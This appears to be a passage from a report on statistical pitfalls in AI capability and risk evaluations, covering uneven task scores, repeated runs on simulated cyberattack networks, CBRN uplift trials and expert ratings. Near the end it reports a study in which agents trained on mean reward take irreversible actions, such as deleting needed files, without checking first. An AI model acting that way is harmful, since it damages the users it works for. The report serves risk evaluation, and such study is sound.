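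Tasks should also be weighted by the hours they take people. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that this estimate weights tasks by human working time. If the work Claude led took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be lower, because supervision takes time, or higher, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

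Timing a whole project avoids the problem. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. (The match with the invented example is a coincidence.) This result already includes any parts of the job that the newer model didn't speed up, in proportion to their share of the work. But those proportions would be different in another project, and because the pilot compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

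### Testing the wrong mix of tasks

An average can also mislead when the benchmark's mix of tasks differs from the mix in real use. This weighting error can occur even when the harm curve is a straight line.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans shows how an average can mislead, using a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. Longer spans sag more. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of their walk on the long spans, so the average length of the span beneath them is 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres, an engineer who averages the spans will wrongly conclude that the bridge is good enough.

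In the full model, the spans are gaps in an AI system's knowledge. Tasks lie along a line, and the system knows the right answers at randomly scattered points. Between two neighbouring points, it estimates answers by drawing a straight line, while the true answer wanders at random. At a distance d into a gap of length X, the expected squared error is:

d(X − d)/X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, and it averages X/6 over a gap of length X. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ long, and a gap of that length has an average error of 1/(6λ). But users land more often in long gaps, so the gap they land in is 2/λ long on average, and the average error they meet is 1/(3λ), twice as large.

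The average error in a gap, X/6, is proportional to the gap's length, so this doubling comes entirely from how the gaps are weighted and not from Jensen's inequality. Improving the system doesn't remove it. Having twice as many known points halves both figures, so users still encounter twice the error measured on the benchmark.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a more general condition. Losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst. If people mostly use a system for what it does well, the benchmark overstates losses in use.

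An average success rate can also rise because the mix of tasks changed, not because agents became more capable. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, according to EconoTimes. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and these rates stay constant. If monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, and coding made up the rest, the average would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

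Weighting errors and averaging errors can occur together. In the three-step cyberattack, the system had a 60% chance of success at each step against easy targets and 20% against hard ones. Suppose the benchmark contains equal numbers of easy and hard targets, but 80% of real attacks are on easy ones. The table shows the chance of damage that each calculation gives.

| Mix of targets | Average first | Convert first |
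|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: half easy | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| Real attacks: 80% easy | 14.1% | 17.4% |

The true figure is 17.4%. Fixing only the averaging error gives 11.2%, and fixing only the weights gives 14.1%. If attackers chose only easy targets, the chance would be 21.6%. The averaging error would then disappear because no spread would remain, but the benchmark's weights would be even further off.

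Gans asks AI providers to publish scores by category of task, so that organisations can reweight them for their own use. Risk evaluators could also use these scores to correct the averaging error. Anthropic's *System Card* reports separate scores for two categories of problem in BioMysteryBench, which tests the analysis of biological data. On problems that human experts had solved, Mythos 5 scored 83.9%, barely above the 82.6% of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. On problems that no human had solved, it scored 46.1%, compared with 29.6% for the earlier model. An average dominated by the problems humans had solved would show little progress. BioMysteryBench doesn't test weapons skills, but if the danger from some capability came mainly from doing what human experts can't, scores on the unsolved problems would be more relevant to risk.

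### Using a system only where it works

People don't have to use an AI system for every task. Gans compares "blind" users, who must rely on the system for everything or nothing, with users who can see how reliable it is on each task and use it only where it helps. For the second group, averaging reliability across tasks first gives the wrong answer even if the tasks are weighted correctly.

Suppose the value of crossing a span of the bridge is 1 minus its length divided by 6. A short span is then worth 0.67 and a long one −0.33. With the correct weights of 20% and 80%, the average is −0.13, so a user who cannot see the spans stays off the bridge and gets zero. A user who can see them crosses only the short ones and gets 0.2 × 0.67, or 0.13. This user's value is zero up to a certain level of reliability and then rises in a straight line, so the curve is convex, with a corner where the rise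 begins. The gap between 0.13 and zero is therefore an averaging error.

The gap between blind and informed users can be large. Under the formula in Gans's full model, when a system is just reliable enough for a blind user to break even, a user who can see its reliability on each task gets about 34% of the value of a perfect system. If the average error is twice as high, the blind user should refuse the system, but the informed user still gets about 18%.

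Gans's argument about ordinary customers also applies to attackers. A system that is too unreliable on average to be worth using could still help a criminal who can tell when it has worked. Checking this is often easy in hacking, where an attacker can run the code and see what happens. It would usually be harder in biology, where it may take weeks in a laboratory. The same average score could therefore indicate more danger in cybersecurity than in biology, even if the scores in both were equally uneven.

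### Reporting the spread

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose publishing a measure of unevenness next to the average. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide the difference by the standard deviation of human scores. Their "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A model that beats the human average by the same number of standard deviations on every task has an index of zero.

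Their example compares two Google models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above expert humans on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gave it a mean of 0.49 and an unevenness index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tasks, scoring 2.29 and 0.47, and was less uneven, with a mean of 1.38 and an index of 0.91.

The change in unevenness can matter as much as the change in the mean. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these skills were a separate route to harm, and that harm rose tenfold with every standard deviation. Averaging the scores before estimating harm would understate it 16-fold for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fourfold for Gemini 3 Pro. It would also overstate the growth in harm from one model to the next, giving a nearly eightfold rise when harm had only doubled. This is because most of the improvement was in the weaker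 skill, which contributed very little harm.

The index gives evaluators the spread that the variance formula needs, but it doesn't show which tasks the model is strong at or how those strengths combine, so the full list of scores is more useful. Morris and colleagues also suggest capping each result, for example at 3 standard deviations, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate the index. When harm rises steeply with skill, the cap hides much of that harm. If harm rises tenfold with each standard deviation, treating a skill at 5 standard deviations as if it were at 3 understates its harm a hundredfold.

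## What repeated runs show

A system may complete a task in only some of its runs, so an average over runs can hide dangerous successes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and it estimates that people would need 20 hours to carry one out. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April 2026 and finished the attack in 3 of its 10 runs. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven averaged about 18.

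Suppose only a complete takeover of the network does any harm. The harm curve then stays at zero up to step 31 and jumps at step 32. Averaging first gives 22 steps and therefore no harm. Converting each run first gives harm in 30% of runs, which is the best estimate for a network like this one. (If an attacker could do damage partway through, the true figure would be higher.)

Here one run is enough to cause the harm, so the outcome of each run is the right input for the harm curve. Applying the curve to single runs was a mistake in the earlier example because harm there required three successes in a row.

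The average number of steps also understates how much changed between models. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Between the two models, the average rose moderately, from 16 to 22 steps, but the number of complete attacks went from none to three in ten.

If we assume that every step is equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure, the average number of steps implies a higher chance of finishing than we see in the real results. A 97.6% chance of success at each step would give an average of 22 steps and a 46% chance of finishing. For Opus 4.6, the same method gives a 22% chance. The difference may arise because a few hard steps stop many runs at the same place, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

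### Newer models and harder networks

The Institute has since tested newer models and built harder networks. The table gives the number of finished runs and the range of true success rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence, calculated with the exact binomial method.

| Model | Simulated network | Finished runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones (32 steps) | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
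| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave an earlier figure of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and a difference of one run could easily be chance. Even Mythos' improvement from three finished runs to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The better evidence of progress is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower,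 which no model had done before.

Zero Energy is the AI Security Institute's hardest network so far and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Each model's result was the same across runs, so averaging its runs introduces no error.

Twelve identical results can still be misleading. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the Institute intended, and no security team was trying to stop them. Such problems affect every run equally, so they don't cause variation between runs and the confidence range doesn't allow for them. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The Institute nevertheless thinks the models can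 probably do more than the test showed, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

### One success or every success

Some attackers can keep trying until something works, while others need every attempt to work, perhaps because a single failure would raise the alarm. If a system has a chance p of success in each run and the runs are independent, the two probabilities are:

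pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Averaging first understates pass^k, which is convex, and overstates pass@k, which is concave.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of target, and a system has no chance against one kind and a 60% chance against the other. Its mean success rate is 30%, which implies a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, chance of at least one success in ten tries against the same target. The true figure is 50%, because at least one of the ten tries will almost certainly succeed against the second kind, and none will against the first. For three successes in three tries, the mean implies a 2.7% chance, while the true figure is half of 0.6³, or 10.8%. Averaging first therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who can retry by a factor of almost two, and understates the danger from one who needs three successes in a row by a factor of four.

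The same uncertainty applies to the Institute's own scores. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the Institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. If Mythos had a 73% chance on every puzzle, it would solve 98% of them given three tries at each. If it always solved 73% of the puzzles and never solved the others, it would still solve 73% with three tries.

Real agents are closer to the second case than the first. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software problems in which automatic tests check the agent's fix. The table compares their measurements for two of the agents with what the mean success rate alone would imply.

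| | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| At least one success in five, measured | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| At least one success in five, from the mean | 87.9% | 99.4% |
| Five successes in five, measured | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Five successes in five, from the mean | 0.5% | 10.3% |

The mean overstates what retries achieve by 35 percentage points for DeepSWE-preview, and it understates reliable success by a factor of about 30.

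The gap grows much larger with more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks in areas such as retail and banking support, and reports 20 runs of each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs. If that were its chance on every task, it would succeed in all 20 runs on about one task in 50,000. It did so on 46.9% of tasks. More than three quarters of Astra's average score must therefore come from tasks that it completes in over 80% of its runs.

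The ranking of models changes too. Astra came fifth on the average score but second on the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, where Claude Opus 5 led with 47.5%. Kimi-K3 solved only 17.6% of tasks in all 20 runs, but it solved 93.9% at least once, more than any other model. If these tasks were attacks, Kimi-K3 would be the most useful model for an attacker who could retry freely, and Opus 5 for one who couldn't risk a failure. A threshold based on the average score would misjudge the risk from both attackers.

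Training can also change one of these figures without changing the other. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, tested the model Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox before and after further training. The average score rose from about 52% to 61%, but with 20 tries per task, the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks. The extra training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do sometimes. If the tasks were dangerous, an attacker with 20 tries would have gained almost nothing from this training, but one who needed reliability would have gained more.

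For comparisons like this, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes two separate tests, one for whether more tasks succeed in all their runs and one for whether the number of successes per task has changed.

### Estimating the chances from a few runs

The formula for pass^k is convex, so putting a noisy observed success rate into it gives an answer that is too high on average. With C successes in N runs, the evaluator can avoid this error exactly by counting the groups of k runs in which every run succeeded and dividing by the number of all possible groups of k runs. Each group is a fair trial of k separate attempts, so the estimate is right on average. Putting the observed rate into the formula amounts to drawing the same run more than once and treating it as new evidence. With 3 successes in 10 runs, only 1 of the 120 possible groups of three consists entirely of successes,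 so the estimate is 0.8%. For pass@k, the evaluator counts the groups with at least one success. In this example there are 85, so the estimate is 71%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power and reports 11.75% for the older model GPT-5.2. The counting method gives 8.7%, because GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks. Most of the difference comes from tasks with one or two failures. For instance, a task with 19 successes in 20 runs adds 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a full success, even though the model failed once.

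The counting method can't estimate the chance of 20 successes from ten runs, because there are no groups of 20 to count. It also gives zero whenever no run succeeds, but this doesn't prove safety, because a system that fails all ten runs could still have a success rate as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, ten more runs would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so a rule that uses the best of ten runs can easily give a different answer when someone repeats the test.

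### Rare successes and many tries

An attacker may be able to make far more runs than an evaluator. If a system completes a task once in every 1,000 runs, 99% of ten-run evaluations will produce no successes, but an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how an average score changes as the number of tries grows. They used existing data from many attempts by the Pythia family of language models at each of 128 mathematics problems. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one try, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average over all the problems improves much more slowly. The negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law, ak^(−b), where a and b are constants. Once most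 problems are solved, this quantity is close to the average failure rate.

The spread of success rates across problems explains the difference. After k tries, a system has probably solved the problems where its success rate is well above 1/k and probably hasn't solved those where it is well below, so the average failure rate depends on how many problems have a success rate below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a rate below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the share left unsolved is proportional to (1/k)^b, which is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient and, under mild technical assumptions, also necessary.

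For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, b is 1 and the average failure rate after k tries is exactly 1/(k + 1). About 9% of problems remain unsolved after ten tries, and about 1% after 100. Calculating from the mean success rate of 50% alone would give only 0.1% unsolved after ten tries. If b is one half, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes 100 times as many tries.

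The power law also means that further attempts keep solving new problems long after we would expect, based on the mean, to have solved them all.

To forecast this, evaluators need to know how many success rates lie close to zero, but those rates are the hardest to measure with few runs. Schaeffer and colleagues count the problems whose rates fall below the smallest rate the runs can detect, then fit a smooth distribution that puts the same share of problems there. On artificial data with a known exponent b, this method had about a tenth of the error of the usual one, which fits a line to the average scores. The forecast still depends on the distribution's assumed shape below the smallest detectable rate.

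### Separating noise from real variation

With only one run per task, an evaluator cannot tell whether a system is equally likely to succeed on every task. If it succeeds 30% of the time on every task, the results are ones and zeros with a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If it succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, the variance is also 0.21.

Running each task a second time distinguishes the two cases. Both runs succeed on 9% of tasks in the first case and on 18% in the second. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the true success rates, the quantity used in the variance formula. An evaluator can estimate it by subtracting the square of the mean score from the share of tasks on which both runs succeed. More runs per task make the estimate more precise.

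The uncertainty of the average score itself also has two parts. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give:

variance of the mean score = τ²/M + q/(NM)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the noise variance of a single run. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. The formula assumes the tasks are a random sample of the kind of work the evaluator cares about.

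Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and the mean score was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. If the capability threshold were an average of 55%, the system would look safely below it, by 2.7 standard errors, when the correct gap is less than one standard error. Unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would reduce the standard error only from 7.3 points to about 7.1.

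This seriously limits what simulated networks can measure, because each one is a single task. Ten runs on The Last Ones measure how often Mythos can take over that network, but not how much its success rate varies across real companies. The newer version finished 6 of 10 runs on one network and 3 of 10 on another, and two networks are far too few to estimate that variation.

Some failures have nothing to do with the system's ability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes runs that failed because, for example, the test environment crashed or the account ran out of credit. The Institute similarly left out GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy because an infrastructure fault cut it short. Counting such runs as failures would lower the mean and add variation that an attacker with working equipment wouldn't face.

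*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes a pass on a task that a system completes only one time in five as luck recorded as competence. That is sensible when choosing an agent for office work. For a dangerous task, the conclusion is nearly the opposite, because an attacker with a 20% chance of success per try has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries against the same target.

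### How much scores change from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in 12 combinations of model, software and settings. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. A reported improvement of two or three points could therefore be chance. To reliably detect a true difference of 2 points, an evaluator needs to run the whole benchmark about nine times for each agent, and about 36 times for a difference of 1 point.

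Setting the models' "temperature" to zero, which should make them choose the most likely next word every time, didn't remove the variation. Small rounding differences in the hardware still occasionally changed a word, which led to larger differences later in the run. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed by a single phrase. One run then searched a particular file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched more widely and solved the problem.

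Agents can behave inconsistently even when the standard deviation of their total scores is only 1.5 points, because averaging over 500 tasks cancels most of the variation in individual results. DeepSWE-preview scored about 34% each time, but it solved only 15.5% of tasks in all five runs.

Run-to-run variation also shows roughly how much of the spread in results is noise. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.5 points, so the variance was about half as large. Around half the variance in single results is therefore noise, and the rest comes from real differences between tasks. Correcting for the averaging error without removing the noise would make the correction about twice as large as it should be.

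### When the mean over runs is enough

The mean success rate is the right summary if every success does the same harm and the harms add up. In the example with success rates of 0% and 60%, 1,000 single attacks on randomly chosen targets lead to 300 successes on average, the same as if every target had a success rate of 30%.

The mean also works if each try is against a new, randomly chosen target. An attacker who makes one attempt at each of ten such targets has a 97% chance of at least one success, as the mean of 30% implies. When all ten tries were against the same target, the true figure was only 50%, because repeated tries don't help against a hopeless target. Real attacks may fall somewhere in between. For instance, ten companies that use the same well-protected software are closer to one target than to ten.

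To calculate pass@k or pass^k, the evaluator should pool the runs of each task but not the tasks themselves, as Milletarì and Kundu recommend.

The mean is also the right figure for estimating an attacker's total cost, which is the number of runs times the mean cost per run. Reports on Zero Energy often gave other figures. Geo News reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, but that was the fastest of its 12 runs. According to Thesis9, that run cost about $50, while the median successful run cost about $168. Neither figure is enough to calculate the cost of 100 attacks, because a few very expensive runs could raise the mean well above the median.

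### Training on the average

Developers also use averages over runs to train models, which can make rare accidents more likely. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) study agents that carry out harmless requests in situations with a hidden danger, such as freeing disk space when some of the files are still needed. An agent can check first, which takes a little effort every time, or act at once, which usually works but occasionally causes irreversible damage.

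Suppose acting at once earns a reward of 10 in 90% of cases and −20 in the other 10%, while checking always earns 6. The mean reward for acting at once is 7, so training on the mean favours it. But a user might dislike a large loss far out of proportion to its size. Dong and colleagues represent this with a concave curve that converts reward into satisfaction. By Jensen's inequality, the satisfaction from the mean reward is then higher than the mean satisfaction, so the mean reward makes risky behaviour look better than it is.

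Their method, tail-aware post-training, replaces an uncertain reward with the certain reward the user would value equally. This is the substitution mean applied to satisfaction instead of harm. With an exponential curve that weights each outcome by e^(−r/10), where r is the reward, the accident gets 69% of the total weight instead of 10%. Acting at once is then worth a certain reward of about −0.7, far below the 6 for checking.

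On two benchmarks, Dong and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a common training method that maximises the mean reward. The table shows how often two of the models caused harm when the hidden danger was present.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained on the mean | Tail-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
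| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |

A third model, Gemma-3-4B, followed the same pattern. The size of the benefit varied widely. Even after tail-aware training, the models still caused harm in most of the dangerous situations on SafeTask.

When Dong and colleagues multiplied the penalties for accidents by four and by eight, most of the dangerous situations still ended in harm. A bigger penalty should work in principle, since if the penalty in the example were 100 instead of 20, acting at once would have a mean reward of −1, and training on the mean would favour checking. The larger penalties failed because GRPO compares several runs of the same task and divides their rewards by the standard deviation of the group. In a group of eight with one disastrous run, that run ends up about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, however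 large the penalty is. The failure therefore comes partly from this rescaling, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the averaging error causes by itself.

On CAPE-Bench, training on the mean raised the share of safe situations in which Qwen3-8B completed its task from 64.8% to 85.9%, but harm in the dangerous situations nearly tripled. A developer who looked only at the usual score might have missed the increase in harm.

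## What studies of people and patterns of use show

An AI system may help some people a lot and others not at all, and an average over people can hide the few who matter most for risk. Suppose ten people try to plan a harmful task with an AI system, and a plan that scores at least 50 out of 100 would work. Without the system, each person would score 20. With it, nine still score 20 and one scores 70. The mean uplift is 5 points and the mean score is 25, half the threshold, yet one person now has a working plan. If all ten had gained 5 points each, the mean uplift would be the same, but nobody would have a working plan.

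Because the harm curve here is a step at 50, converting each person's score to harm before averaging gives the share of people who score 50 or higher.

A significance test on the mean gain would miss the person who succeeded, whatever their score. When one person in a group of ten gains something and the other nine gain nothing, the mean gain is always exactly one standard error above zero, and researchers usually look for about two. A larger gain doesn't change this, because it raises the mean and the standard error in the same proportion.

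A trial of ten people can't establish much about the share either. One success in ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, at 95% confidence. If one person in 20 could do the task with the system's help, 60% of ten-person trials would include no such person. The trial also needs a comparison group, since the person who succeeded might have managed without AI. Even with ten people in each group, three successes with AI and none without would be weak evidence, because if AI made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the AI group 11% of the time.

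In most trials each person does the task either with AI or without it, so researchers can't observe how much any one person gained. They can still estimate the change in expected harm by converting each person's score to harm, averaging the results within each group, and subtracting one average from the other.

### Plans and protocols

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no expertise in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 used Claude Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working.

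The mean number of failures was 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, but the best protocol in each group had two. The typical user did better with the newer model, while the best user did no better. (With groups this small, the best result depends heavily on who happens to take part.)

Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the Mythos Preview group averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. Since a single failure ruins a protocol, this rule could miss a group that wrote working protocols or flag one that wrote none. If half the group wrote flawless protocols and the other half had four failures each, the mean would be 2 and the result wouldn't count as notable. If everyone had one failure, the mean would be 1 and the result would count, even though no protocol would work.

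The actual averaging error was probably small, because at most two of the 12 protocols had fewer than four failures. Suppose a user had an independent 50% chance of finding and fixing each failure. Using the mean of 4.3 failures gives a 5% chance of ending up with a working protocol. If two protocols had two failures each and the other ten shared the rest equally, calculating the chance for each protocol and then averaging gives 7%.

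Anthropic used a different rule for a trial in which ten biologists planned catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview. One credible plan that owed a lot to the model would have met the rule, provided the results were also distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan qualified. Under a rule like this, nine failures can't offset one success, but ten failures among ten people, like ten failed runs, are still consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%.

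A much larger study by Amazon used both averages and shares. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write, but not carry out, plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In biology, 49 people used an unreleased AI model from the start, and 90 started with only the internet. Half of those 90 later revised their plans with the model.

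The study's test for "material uplift" requires AI to raise the average score on some measure by at least 10% of the scale. The increase must be statistically significant and appear in both new and revised plans. Only radiological planning passed, and Amazon added safeguards there before wider release. Biology didn't pass, yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better for 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans, nearly twice the study's 10% limit for this measure.

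These two biology results don't prove that there was a dangerous group behind the average, because they measure different things and the expert-level rating had no comparison group. But the test for material uplift could easily miss such a group. If one person in ten benefited and the rest gained nothing, that person would have to move from the bottom of the scale to the top to raise the mean by 10% of the range. The significance test wouldn't help much, because it compares the plans' ranks. Even if a tenth of the 49 AI users jumped above everyone else, the result would shift by only about one standard error.

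Gupta and colleagues also asked experts to estimate each plan's chance of delivering a weapon, and reported an average of 7% for biology. Averaging these estimates is safe, as it is for success rates in single attacks, because each is already a probability.

### Work in the laboratory

A good plan doesn't guarantee success in the lab. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

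That outcome is already the share of people who passed a threshold, so it contains no averaging error. But so few people succeeded that the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

AI users did tend to get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Many people may have gained a little without more of them reaching the end, which is the reverse of the ten-person example. That would still matter for risk if those people could finish with a few more months of work.

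Hong and colleagues also tested whether AI helped some people more than others. They used only the cell culture task, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. They found no sign that the benefit depended on nonverbal reasoning or on earlier experience with biology or AI.

A trial that finds no clear difference in AI's effect between groups of users is weak evidence that everyone benefits equally. Suppose researchers split a trial into two equal halves, such as people with and without experience, and compare AI's effect in each. Each half's estimate has twice the variance of the estimate for the whole group, and subtracting one from the other adds their variances. The comparison therefore needs four times as many people to be as precise as the whole-group estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that users differ in ways that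 matter substantially for outcomes, and says such comparisons need particular care over sample size. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, says researchers don't yet fully understand which user characteristics matter.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. With so few people, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would appear 26% of the time even if AI made no difference. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. As with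 repeated runs of an AI system, the apparent benefit depends on how many tries people get.

### Who takes part, and how well they use AI

AI has improved novices' performance more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on difficult biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI averaged 28%, compared with 5% for novices and 22% for experts working without it.

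Ten of the participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI, so the design can show who gained from using it. But having these ten people answer more questions wouldn't show how other people would do, just as more runs of the same tasks don't show how a system would do on new ones. Zhang and colleagues mainly report averages for each set of problems, although they also plot the top half of performers separately.

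In an article for METR (2026), a co-author of the eight-week laboratory trial points out that such trials measure the AI model together with people's skill at using it. They may therefore understate what the model could do for someone who had learned to use it well. In that trial, some people hardly used AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for it to examine. But the heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone doesn't seem to be enough.

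A determined attacker may resemble the most skilled participant more than the average one. If so, the share of participants above the bar could also understate the risk, because a larger share of attackers would be above it.

### When experts disagree

Disagreement between expert ratings may be measurement noise or real variation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that experts in chemical and biological defence had developed attack scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts gave it 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third chemistry expert gave it 0, meaning it provided no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time.

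The three chemistry ratings (3, 3 and 0) average 2. Suppose harm is 1 unit at level 0 and rises tenfold with each level. If the model gave everyone the same help and the experts scored it differently, the average rating is a reasonable estimate and the harm is about 100 units. If the model gave specialist help to two people and nothing useful to the third, the harms are 1,000, 1,000 and 1 units, which average 667, nearly seven times as much.

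Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in the help the model gave, since each expert rated a scenario that he or she had developed with it. Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. Anthropic found that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 could do more for chemists who had more expertise.

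Expertise doesn't always make such a difference, though. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, two of the three teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included specialists. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams were slightly ahead, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

Noise must also account for some of the variation in scores, because two experts can score the same conversation differently. Anthropic could measure this noise by asking two experts to rate each conversation independently, which would separate it from real differences, as a second run of each task would.

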